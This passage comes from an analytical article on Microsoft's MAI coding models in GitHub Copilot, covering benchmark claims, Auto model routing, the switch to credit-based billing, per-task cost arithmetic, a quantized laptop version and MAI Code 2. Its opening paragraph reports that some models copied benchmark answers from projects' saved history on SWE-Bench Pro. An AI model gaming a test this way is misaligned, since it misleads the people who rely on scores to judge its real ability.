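Copying is a more serious worry. The Decoder reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June after some models had copied answers from the projects' saved history. Microsoft AI knew models could do this and deleted the later history from its training tasks. The MAI-Code-1-Flash model card doesn't state whether Microsoft AI did the same for the benchmark.

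### Outside tests and everyday use

Outside testers had little chance to check Microsoft's results. Testing firms usually connect models to their own harness, but in June the model ran only inside Copilot in Visual Studio Code. Willison could not try it on launch day, and a week later Tech Times was still waiting for independent tests in real projects. Neither Scale Labs' nor Vals AI's leaderboard lists the model. Vals AI has since retired Terminal-Bench 2.0 because the best models score too close together, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now uses three newer tests, none of which is from SWE-Bench.

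The next best evidence is Microsoft's own data from Copilot users, published at the end of July. Microsoft first compared people who had chosen different models between 2 June and 24 July. Haiku wrote 10% fewer tokens per exchange with the user, but its users needed 28% more exchanges before they saved a finished change to the project. They also kept 8% less of its code in that change. But people who pick different models may be doing different work, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

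Microsoft therefore ran a trial through Auto, which assigned the models without asking the user. Haiku used 11% more tokens in total than MAI-Code-1-Flash, so Microsoft's model used about 10% fewer. That is close to the savings on SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2 in June, and far below 60%. Users assigned to Haiku were also 11% less likely to come back within two days. Microsoft didn't publish the number of users or the underlying rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

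In the July figures, users of two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code, kept 3% to 6% more of the code they got than users of MAI-Code-1-Flash did. Those models wrote 67% and 94% more tokens per exchange.

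## How Copilot users got the model and what it cost

GitHub released MAI-Code-1-Flash in stages. On 2 June about 10% of individual users in Visual Studio Code got it, according to a footnote to Microsoft AI's keynote transcript. They could select it in Copilot's model picker or get it through Auto without selecting it themselves. The launch covered the Free, Pro, Pro+ and Max plans, and GitHub added the Student plan to its list on 5 June.

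On 18 June the model became available in Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, GitHub's website and mobile app, and more code editors, including Visual Studio, Xcode, Eclipse and JetBrains editors. An editor's note dated 24 June in GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces* (2026) added the cloud agent to the list. Microsoft's model was now an option in both agents that had used Anthropic's models by default, although GitHub was still giving individual users access gradually.

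Business and enterprise customers did not get the model until 26 June, and it was off by default. According to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026), an administrator had to enable it before employees could use it. Auto follows the same policies, so employees could not get the model through Auto either until an administrator enabled it.

Some of these customers were annoyed, and one asked on GitHub's discussion forum why people paying for a premium product didn't get the model first. Microsoft planned to improve the model with usage signals from consumer plans and promised not to train on business customers' data. It could therefore learn more from individual users in the first weeks, which may be part of the reason they got it earlier.

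GitHub scheduled the model's retirement from Copilot for 10 September, 100 days after the launch and 76 days after business customers got access.

### How Auto chooses a model

By the time of the launch, Auto had begun to consider the task as well as spare capacity when choosing a model. In early 2026 Microsoft had added a simple classifier that decided whether a request needed a strong model or a weak one. On 20 May it replaced the classifier in Visual Studio Code with a router. According to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026), the router weighs several features of the task as well as each model's availability and reliability.

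Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, explain how the router works. All of them work at Microsoft. A small language model first gives the user's message four scores between 0 and 1, for the reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it requires. A configuration file holds the same four scores for every model in the pool, based on public benchmarks, along with each model's cost. For each model, the router then adds up the shortfall across the four skills:

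shortfall = sum of [weight × max(0, score required − model's score)]

The router excludes any model that has technical problems or a shortfall above a set limit, then picks the cheapest of the rest.

Suppose the export bug from earlier needs 0.2 for reasoning, 0.2 for code generation, 0.5 for debugging and 0.3 for tool use, and a small model scores 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The model falls short only on debugging, by 0.1. With all weights at 1 and a limit of 0.2, Copilot uses it if no cheaper model qualifies. A crash that occurs only when two customers order at the same moment might need 0.7 for reasoning and 0.8 for debugging. The small model's total shortfall is then 0.7, which is over the limit, so Copilot uses a larger model. Extra skill at writing code doesn't make up for weak debugging, because the formula counts only shortfalls.

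To train the router, the researchers had a cheap model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger one, GPT-5.3-Codex, answer the same requests from Copilot users who had agreed to share data. A third model graded both answers. Each request got a score that was high if the stronger model did much better and zero if it did no better. This method works less well for requests that depend on a project's files, which the grader often couldn't see. The researchers gave many of those requests a high default score, which makes the router less likely to send such work to small models.

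On SWE-Bench Verified, one setting of the router solved 74.0% of the problems. Sending every problem to Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 74.2% but cost more than twice as much. Microsoft also compared the router with the older version of Auto in a trial on real users. Errors per exchange fell 17.7% and cost per request fell 2.3%, but Microsoft's total bill stayed about the same because people made more requests.

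Auto chooses a model when a conversation starts and again only after Copilot has compressed the earlier part of it. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that a model provider can cache text it has already processed and charge less to reuse it, but a different model has to process everything again. The drawback is that the choice depends heavily on the first message. In the version that Garg and colleagues describe, the router uses at most 512 tokens of that message and nothing from the project. A user who opens with "can you fix this?" may get a small model for a hard job and keep it for twenty exchanges. The researchers attributed 40% of the 50 cases in which routing harmed quality most to ambiguous requests.

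Users can find out which model they got only afterwards. In Copilot Chat, they hover over the answer to see the model's name. Copilot CLI displays it in the terminal, and the cloud agent gives it at the end of its response, according to GitHub. None of these displays includes the reason for the choice. Microsoft has built a tool that shows the four scores, but Garg and colleagues describe it as an internal prototype. They also acknowledge, in effect, that routing trades a little quality for savings among people "who did not explicitly" choose a model. Anyone with the model picker can switch Auto off, however.

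### Why routing matters more than the picker

People use a new model in the picker only if they notice it and switch from one they already like. With Auto, Microsoft can route requests to a new model by editing the configuration file. Garg and colleagues report that the router sends most of its traffic to the cheaper models in the pool, and that in one test a newly added model received requests on the first day. The test covered everyone who used Auto in Visual Studio Code's chat over 14 days, close to two million people.

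Auto reached all plans on GitHub's website and mobile app on 17 June, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). A week later it became the only option on the Free and Student plans, under GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026), so those users could no longer choose whether to use MAI-Code-1-Flash. On 1 July, Auto began selecting models based on the task in Copilot CLI, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026). GitHub was also planning controls that would let companies require their staff to use Auto.

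Auto's 10% discount gives paid subscribers a reason to choose it. According to GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* (2026), published the day before the launch, Auto may also serve individual users models that GitHub is still evaluating, unless they turn this off.

None of this guaranteed that MAI-Code-1-Flash would do much of the work. It couldn't accept images, so Auto sends any message with a picture to a model that can. GitHub's 17 June announcement named four models as examples of Auto's choices, but not Microsoft's. Auto also favours the cheapest suitable model, and Copilot had models cheaper than MAI-Code-1-Flash.

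### The change to usage-based billing

MAI-Code-1-Flash arrived one day after the biggest change to Copilot's prices in years. Until the end of May, paying subscribers had a monthly allowance of premium requests. A message to a standard model used one request, however long the work took, and a message to a more expensive model used several. Subscribers who ran out could keep working with a cheaper model.

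GitHub (2026) announced in April that this would end on 1 June. Its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, wrote that a quick question and an hours-long agent session could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had been paying much of the difference, and he called the system "no longer sustainable".

Subscribers now get AI credits, each worth one US cent. Each exchange uses credits based on the number of tokens and the model's price, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. Code completion uses no credits on paid plans. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, and users who run out must pay for more, upgrade or wait. Subscribers on annual plans kept premium requests until their plan expired, but GitHub raised the number of premium requests that models used.

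The old allowances below come from *GitHub Copilot's New AI Credits Billing* (2026), a guide for subscribers, and the new ones from GitHub.

| Plan | Monthly price | Premium requests before June | Credits from June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 1,500 | 7,000 |
| Max | $100 | new plan | 20,000 |
| Business | $19 per user | 300 | 1,900 (3,000 until the end of August) |
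| Enterprise | $39 per user | 1,000 | 3,900 (7,000 until the end of August) |

At first GitHub planned to give individual subscribers only as many credits as their subscription price would buy, which was 1,000 on Pro. After users asked whether that would be enough, GitHub (2026) added a "flex allotment" of 500 credits on Pro and 3,100 on Pro+, which it can change at any time.

The new Pro allowance provided five credits for each premium request in the old one, so subscribers could do more than before only if their requests averaged fewer than five credits. Agent users' requests used far more. In Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?*, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, used about 94 credits to build a Minesweeper game from a single prompt. At that rate, a Pro subscriber could build about 16 such games a month, compared with 300 under the old allowance if each took one premium request.

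This is why users objected so strongly, even though subscription prices had not gone up. Ars Technica collected complaints from people who had used a month's credits in less than a day. Another user tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 cautiously and still spent 840 credits, more than half a month's Pro allowance. GitHub estimated that some users' earlier usage would cost thousands of dollars a month under the new prices. The most extreme figure is in the title of Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes*. People with small bills had little reason to post about them, so these reports don't indicate what a typical subscriber paid.

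Auto also drew criticism. Ars Technica warned that some users had seen it pick expensive models for very simple questions. In a Hacker News thread about Microsoft's launch post, one commenter wrote that Auto had chosen a "9x model" the day before and used up a month's quota in an afternoon. GitHub had said in May that Auto was limited to models that used at most one premium request per message. GitHub and the commenter could both be right if the commenter had an annual plan, because higher rates for those plans took effect on 1 June.

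### What a task cost

Microsoft's launch-day model card gave the price as "to be finalized", though Microsoft AI's keynote notes already promised that it would be lower than Haiku's. GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed these prices in June, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
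| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $0.025 | $2.00 |

Storing new text in Haiku's cache also costs $1.25 per million tokens. Microsoft's model was 25% cheaper than Haiku for input and 10% cheaper for output. Its prices were the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so Microsoft may have set them more to match a competitor than to reflect its own costs. The August successor's list price was 73% lower, which GitHub attributed to efficiency gains.

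At the token counts from Microsoft's June tests, the output for an average SWE-Bench Verified task cost:

- MAI-Code-1-Flash: 10,800 × $4.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.049, or about 5 credits
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 27,300 × $5.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.137, or about 14 credits

That is a saving of 64%, almost all of it from shorter answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the two models' answers were nearly the same length, the saving is only 15%.

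Output is often the smaller part of an agent's bill, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. At the rate in the earlier example (5,000 tokens in the first call and 2,000 more in each later one), a thirty-call job uses 1.02 million input tokens, of which only 63,000 are new. At the full input price, that input would cost 77 cents with MAI-Code-1-Flash, nearly 16 times as much as the output.

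Caching lowers this cost a great deal. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports that about 94% of the input to Anthropic's models in Copilot's agent comes from the cache. The share of repeated text in this example is the same. If all the repeated text is cached, the input costs 12 cents on MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is still more than twice the cost of the output. On Haiku the input costs 17 cents, including the charge for storing new text. Including output, the job costs about 17 cents on MAI-Code-1-Flash and 31 cents on Haiku, so the saving from using Microsoft's model falls from 64% to 46%.

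The number of calls affects the total cost more than either price does. Halving the calls to fifteen would cut the input cost by almost two-thirds, because the later calls are the longest. Pauses can also raise the cost. Caldwell and U note that OpenAI's default cache empties after about five to ten minutes without activity, and the whole conversation so far is then billed at full price on the next call.

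Ars Technica's Minesweeper game fits this pattern. If all 94 credits had paid for output, Haiku would have written 188,000 tokens, far more than such a small game needs, so most of the credits probably went to input.

### What developers said after using it

Most posts on GitHub's forum came from people still waiting for the model. One Visual Studio user, facing costs 20 to 30 times higher, called the model "maybe the only thing" that could keep them on Copilot. Three posts came from people who had clearly tried it, and their opinions of it differed.

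The most enthusiastic developer had used Microsoft's model for a few days and called it "AMAZING" for its speed and low token use. The developer found it as good as GPT-5.3-Codex, which Auto often picked, and would recommend it over Claude Sonnet 4.6 for many tasks because of the price. But Microsoft's model made some mistakes and skipped parts of complicated requests, so the developer kept sessions short and focused.

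Another user wrote that the model was "NOT good even for small tasks" and made many mistakes. The third liked it but went back to Haiku because Microsoft's model couldn't accept images. That user was adjusting web pages with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser, and needed a model that could check screenshots.

Three posts are too few to judge a model, but Microsoft's July data from Visual Studio Code covers far more people. Users there accepted 10% fewer suggestions from Haiku, and 7% fewer from GPT-5.4 mini, than from MAI-Code-1-Flash. In the trial through Auto, GPT-5.4 mini used 13% more tokens than MAI-Code-1-Flash, and both cost the same per token.

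## The August update, MAI Code 1.1 Flash

GitHub released MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on 11 August 2026, ten weeks after the model it replaced. The new version accepts images as well as text and costs about a quarter as much. According to Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), feedback showed that developers cared about work in the terminal and in .NET, so the team focused on those two areas. .NET is Microsoft's platform for building software, and most .NET programmers write in C#.

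The June model reached a tenth of individual users in one code editor on its first day. GitHub began offering the August model in ten places at once, including Copilot CLI, the cloud agent and the mobile app. Paying subscribers could select it, while Free and Student users could get it only through Auto. Microsoft also lists it on Foundry as a preview that companies can connect to their own harness (Microsoft, *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash*, 2026).

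Microsoft trained the August model in much the same way as the June one, but added fewer than a million images to the training data, mainly screenshots and layouts of user interfaces. The total parameter count rose from 137 billion to 138 billion, and the extra billion parameters probably process the images. The model card lists the same round numbers of practice tasks and reinforcement learning environments as in June, so it is unclear what Microsoft changed to improve terminal and .NET work.

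### A quarter of the price

GitHub's prices, in US dollars per million tokens, were:

| | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.75 | $0.20 |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.02 |
| Output | $4.50 | $1.20 |

All three prices fell by 73%. The thirty-call job that cost about 17 cents on the June model costs about 4 cents on the August model, assuming it still takes thirty calls. A Pro subscriber's 1,500 monthly credits would pay for roughly 350 such jobs instead of 90. People still on annual plans could send four messages for one premium request.

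GitHub attributed the cut to a more efficient model and more efficient serving, which is how its data centres run the model. Both versions use about 5 billion parameters per token, so computation can't have fallen by anything like 73%. Better serving may explain much of the difference, but Microsoft may also have accepted a smaller profit. The June price had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. By late November GitHub listed another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at exactly the August model's three prices, though Luna had an extra charge for storing text in the cache. It isn't clear which company set those prices first.

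By then the August model was no longer among the cheapest in Copilot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 each cost about half as much, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Haiku's price rises fivefold when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, which can easily happen in a long agent session.

### Checking the headline gains

Microsoft advertised a 22% improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a 15% improvement on .NET tasks and 25% fewer tokens per task. Microsoft gives these results in the model card:

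| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 10,800 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 72.6% | 8,600 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 9,400 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 51.7% | 14,200 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 62.9% | 17,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | 60.7% | 21,900 |

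The 22% is a relative increase. The pass rate rose by 11.2 percentage points, from 46 of the 89 tasks to 56. That is a real improvement for ten weeks' work, though with so few tasks, luck could account for part of it. The June model scored 54.8% on the older version of the benchmark, so its 51.7% may be a low starting point. Microsoft's announcement says the gain was in Copilot CLI, but the card says the tests ran in a harness based on Visual Studio Code.

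Nobody outside Microsoft can check the .NET figure. The company didn't name the test, give either model's score or include any .NET result in the card.

Microsoft's claim of 25% fewer tokens matches neither benchmark. Compared with the June model, the August model used 20% fewer tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and 20% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Microsoft may have measured the 25% in everyday Copilot use, since the sentence making the claim mentions Copilot but no benchmark. Or someone may have confused tokens per task with tasks per token. Dividing the June model's 10,800 tokens on SWE-Bench Verified by the August model's 8,600 gives 1.26, so the August model completes about 25% more tasks with the same number of tokens. That would justify the phrase "25% greater token efficiency", which Microsoft uses elsewhere in the announcement, but not "25% fewer tokens".

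The increase on Terminal-Bench matters less because the August model also solved more tasks. If the averages include failed attempts, both versions used about 27,000 tokens per solved task.

The August model also overtook GPT-5.4 mini in terminal work, where the June model had been nine points behind. It led by only two tasks but used 22% fewer tokens. On SWE-Bench Verified, it was 3.4 points ahead and used 9% fewer tokens. But GPT-5.4 mini was five months old by then. Microsoft left GPT-5.6 Luna out of the comparison, although it was already in Copilot and users had kept more of its code than of the June model's.

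### Building web pages from text and pictures

With the August model, a programmer can paste in a picture of a broken page, or a designer's sketch, and ask for code to match. Microsoft published three tests of this kind of work, each of which asks for a web application or page:

| Test | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2WebApp, from a written description | 74.1% | 11.5% | 58.3% |
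| ScreenShot2WebApp, from a screenshot | 42.1% | 10.0% | 39.3% |
| Vision2Web, level 3 | 11.5% | 13.7% | 10.1% |

Text2WebApp and ScreenShot2WebApp are Microsoft's own tests, and the company hasn't published the tasks, their number or the scoring rules. Haiku's results on them are suspiciously low, given that it matched Microsoft's model in June on the visual coding test Artifacts Bench and solves more than two-thirds of SWE-Bench Verified. Haiku also wrote an average of 60,000 tokens per task on Text2WebApp, compared with 17,100 for the August model. Since it wrote so much and still failed almost nine times in ten, it may have been hitting a limit in the test harness or breaking a formatting rule.

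Haiku was ahead on Vision2Web, the one test that Microsoft didn't label internal, though it used more than twice as many tokens as the August model. All three models failed more than 85% of the Vision2Web tasks. The results suggest that the August model can use pictures about as well as GPT-5.4 mini, and with fewer tokens on Microsoft's own tests. Its six-to-one lead over Haiku on Text2WebApp deserves little weight until someone else repeats the result.

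Microsoft also left the June model out of this table. The June model couldn't have done the two tests that need images, but Microsoft could have tested it on Text2WebApp to measure how much the new version had improved at making web pages.

### Code survival and return visits

Microsoft wrote that the most important gains came from live use, where "code survival rose 4% and return visits increased 9%." Microsoft didn't define either measure in the announcement, but it had used similar ones in its July study of the June model.

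In that study, code survival was the percentage of a model's code still in the file after ten minutes of active editing. If Copilot writes 100 lines and the programmer deletes or rewrites 20 of them in that time, the survival rate is 80%. A relative rise of 4% would bring it to about 83%. This measures whether the programmer found the code good enough to keep, which a benchmark's hidden tests can't measure. But ten minutes is short, so code that passes a quick look and fails the next morning still counts as a success.

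The July study measured the share of users who returned within two days and within four. The choice of period can change the result greatly. Users whom Auto had assigned to Haiku were 11% less likely than the June model's users to return within two days, but 37% less likely to return within four. Microsoft did not give a period for the 9% figure in August.

The baseline for the comparison was presumably the June model. The announcement gives no dates, number of users or underlying rates, and it doesn't specify whether Auto assigned the two models at random or people chose them. Random assignment would make the figures much stronger evidence. If the figures were ready on release day, they must come from a trial before the release. GitHub could run such a trial by letting Auto give individual users a model still under evaluation.

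Several things besides better code could raise the two figures:

- A cheaper model may attract simpler requests, and programmers keep more of the code for simple requests.
- Users whose credits last longer can come back more often, even if the answers are no better.
- Microsoft said that answers appeared 25% faster, which might bring people back by itself.
- People with screenshots no longer had to switch to another model.
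- Someone who returns to repair yesterday's faulty code also counts as a return visit.

A randomised trial would remove the problem of different requests, but not the effects of speed or image input. Microsoft can fairly count those as advantages of the August model, but not as evidence of better code. I take the two figures as a sign that users didn't find the cheaper model worse. The figures are too small, and the description too short on detail, to support much more.

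### A version that runs on a laptop

On 7 October Microsoft made the August model available to download. The full model needs far more memory than any ordinary laptop has, so Microsoft reduced its size through quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. The memory for the parameters is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At the usual 16 bits, 138 billion parameters take 276 GB. At 3 bits they take about 52 GB.

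Three bits can represent only eight values, so quantization to three bits rounds parameters heavily. If the eight values for a group of parameters run from −0.4 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Most rounding errors do little harm, but some parts of a model are more sensitive to them, so engineers give those parts more bits. Vijayan (2026), in *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs*, describes the result as a mixed-precision file of 53 GB. The Korean reporter 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다*, gives the average as about 3.3 bits. That average implies a file of 57 GB, or 53 if Microsoft measured it in binary gigabytes, a larger unit that many programs use.

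Rounding matters more for code than for prose, because one wrong character in a name can stop a program or invalidate a request to the harness. Microsoft's tests suggest that the model lost little accuracy. According to 송, the small version solved 70.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 72.6% for the version in the data centre. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the small version scored higher, with 66.3% against 62.9%. Rounding a model's parameters is very unlikely to improve it, and the difference is three tasks, so luck or different settings are more likely causes.

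Microsoft recommends a computer with more than 120 GB of memory, over twice the size of the file. It doesn't break that figure down, but 송 reports several things besides the file that need memory. The largest is probably the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with each file the agent opens. With a full context window of 256,000 tokens, memory use peaks at 75.5 GB, so the cache and the software that runs the model add more than 20 GB to the size of the file. The operating system, the code editor and the project's tests also need memory. A computer with 64 GB could load the file but would have little memory left for a long session. 96 GB might be enough if the programmer ran little else.

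Microsoft had in mind Windows PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, such as its own Surface Laptop Ultra, which has up to 128 GB of memory that the processor and graphics chip share. On such a PC, Vijayan measured a median of 51 tokens per second with 120,000 tokens already in the context. At that speed, an answer of 8,600 tokens, the average on SWE-Bench Verified, takes almost three minutes. The model reads faster than it writes, but a new text of 64,000 tokens still takes over a minute. The mixture-of-experts design makes even these speeds possible, since the computer has to fetch only the active parameters from memory for each token. A small draft model also speeds up writing by predicting several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together.

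Microsoft promoted the download partly as a way to save money, because Copilot doesn't charge for work done by a model on the user's own computer. After the August price cut, the savings are very small. A thirty-call job costs 4 cents, so a programmer would have to run about 25,000 such jobs to save $1,000.

Microsoft promised experimental access to the downloaded model in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and Visual Studio Code by the end of October. Jaloza (2026), in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, wrote that Copilot would automatically decide which tasks to run on the PC and which to send to a larger model in the cloud. On 4 November Vijayan published a recording of the model running through Copilot on an RTX Spark PC, where it searched a project for unused code and drew up a plan for removing it. The connection therefore worked inside Microsoft, but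 GitHub does not appear to have published a release note opening it to users. GitHub had explained in October how to find and use local models in Copilot CLI, so owners of a suitable PC may have been able to connect the downloaded model themselves.

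## MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash

Microsoft released two more coding models in Copilot on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers. MAI Code 2 is the larger model, a possibility GitHub had left open in June when it spoke of "a new wave". GitHub recommends it for deep debugging, restructuring code and changes that span many files. MAI Code 2 Flash continues the line of small models and suits explanations, targeted edits and routine fixes. According to *코파일럿 MAI Code 2* (송, 2026), GitHub classes the larger model as "powerful", alongside OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Flash as "lightweight".

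The rollout was much faster than in June. Both models appeared at once in the editors, Copilot CLI, the cloud agent and the mobile app. Every paid plan includes both, while the Free and Student plans include only Flash. Business customers had to switch on the two earlier MAI models themselves, but they got the new models automatically unless an administrator had opted out. The August model leaves Copilot on 18 December, which gives its users a month to move.

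Outside Copilot, Flash is in limited preview on Foundry. Microsoft has promised to offer both models on OpenRouter, Vercel and several other services but has given no dates, according to *MAI Code 2* in the software directory TrustList. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* reports that Microsoft also adapted Flash into MAI Work Flash for its Microsoft 365 products.

Much less is known about how Microsoft built these models than about the earlier ones. TrustList found no context window or licence in the announcement, and Microsoft does not appear to have published model cards, so the models' size and training are unclear. Flash costs about a tenth as much per token as MAI Code 2, which suggests it is much smaller, though prices also depend on what rivals charge.

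Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned either model for fundamental science or very long agent tasks. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) nonetheless promotes prices low enough to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". The two statements are compatible, because an agent can work around the clock on a queue of short jobs. But a programmer who leaves the cloud agent working overnight on one large job is giving it the kind of task that Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned the models for.

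### Where "96% of Opus" comes from

Microsoft AI claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the price. To get the 98% and 96% figures, Microsoft compared the models' average pass rates across Terminal-Bench 2.1, FrontierCode v1.1, DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Atlas. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the repaired set of terminal tasks that Microsoft also used in August. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainers would merge it.

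| Model | Average pass rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | 63.2% | $0.309 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | $0.761 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | $6.306 |

The arithmetic is correct, and Microsoft even rounded the performance figures down, from 98.6% and 96.8%.

*Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) attributes the scores to "Microsoft's official MSBench suite". MSBench is more likely to be the platform on which Microsoft runs other people's tests than a separate test. 송 writes that three of the four evaluations ran on Microsoft's own platform. The exception was probably FrontierCode, since Microsoft left it out of Flash's average. The 63.2% that Aleinikov gives for MSBench is also exactly the mean of the four benchmark scores, so it doesn't include a fifth set of tasks.

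Microsoft says it picked these benchmarks because they best reflect how people use Copilot. That is reasonable, and Copilot subscribers should care more about such tasks than about olympiad mathematics. But it also let Microsoft choose the tests used to compare its models with its rivals'.

Two settings affect the results. Microsoft ran the models in Copilot CLI without subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent can give parts of a job to, so a model that is good at dividing up work could not benefit from that skill. Microsoft also ran every model at maximum reasoning effort, which lets a model write at great length before it answers. This setting raises the cost of a model that reasons a lot, and few people would choose it for everyday coding.

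### The temporary discount

Microsoft calculated its own models' costs at half price. The discount ends on 17 May 2027, six months after the launch. Aleinikov gives MAI Code 2's prices before and after that date. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives those of Opus, and Aleinikov (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, puts GPT-6.1 Sol at half the price of Opus. In US dollars per million tokens:

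| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, until 17 May 2027 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| MAI Code 2, afterwards | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol loses most of its price advantage over Opus on requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, where the gap shrinks to about 6%.

At list price, an average task on MAI Code 2 costs $0.618 instead of $0.309. That is still only 10% of the cost of Opus, but it is 81% of the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, up from about 40%, so most of the advertised saving over Sol disappears. A company choosing a model for the next few years should use the list-price figures.

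The prices also give a rough idea of how many tokens each model used. MAI Code 2's list price is half that of GPT-6.1 Sol, but its tasks cost 81% as much, which implies that it used about 60% more tokens. Microsoft had promoted its June model for its short answers, but MAI Code 2 seems to be wordier than GPT-6.1 Sol in this comparison. Opus's list price is four times MAI Code 2's, but its tasks cost ten times as much, which implies that it used about two and a half times as many tokens. These estimates are loose because the companies give different discounts for cached text.

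The "5%" figure combines a list price one quarter of Opus's, a temporary 50% discount, and token use about 40% of Opus's at its most expensive setting. Only the list price difference is likely to hold for a subscriber who runs Opus at a lower setting next summer.

Flash's figures change more. Microsoft AI claims that Flash matches OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20%. 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, gives the pass rates, and the last column divides each model's cost at list price by its pass rate:

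| Model | Average pass rate | Cost per task, discounted | Cost per task, list price | Cost per solved task, list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 Flash | 61.0% | $0.052 | $0.104 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.1% | no discount | $0.080 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53.9% | no discount | about $0.26 | about $0.48 |

Flash costs 35% less per task than Luna with the discount, but will cost 30% more once it ends. Flash solves more tasks, which makes up for part of the difference, but Luna will still be slightly cheaper per solved task. Flash will still be cheaper than Haiku, at about 40% of the cost per task.

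MAI Code 2 averages 67.0% on the three benchmarks it shares with Flash, six points above Flash's 61.0%. MAI Code 2's overall average of 63.2% also includes FrontierCode, one of the harder benchmarks, so it isn't directly comparable with Flash's average.

Copilot subscribers pay these prices in AI credits. If every job resembled these benchmark tasks at maximum effort, the Pro plan's 1,500 monthly credits would cover 48 jobs on MAI Code 2 now and 24 from late May. They would cover 19 on GPT-6.1 Sol and two on Opus.

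### How an average hides the gap on SWE-Atlas

The average puts MAI Code 2 two points behind Opus, but the difference varies greatly from one test to another. Aleinikov gives the separate scores:

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points | MAI Code 2 as a share of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 | 107% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 | 106% |
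| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 | 93% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 | 75% |

MAI Code 2 leads on the two tests where both models score higher and trails on the two where both score lower. Its leads total 10.1 points and its deficits 18.4. The net deficit of 8.3 points makes its average across the four tests about two points lower.

Aleinikov calls the SWE-Atlas result a "cliff" and describes the benchmark's tasks as complex work at the scale of a whole project. GitHub recommends MAI Code 2 for similar work. The model fails 57% of SWE-Atlas tasks, compared with 42% or 43% for Opus, so its users would have about a third more failures to deal with.

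How much this matters depends on a team's mix of work. Suppose a bank is replacing an old payments system, and 70% of its tasks resemble SWE-Atlas while 10% resemble each of the other three tests. The expected pass rates are then:

- MAI Code 2: 0.7 × 43.1 + 0.1 × (84.6 + 73.2 + 52.0) = 51.2%
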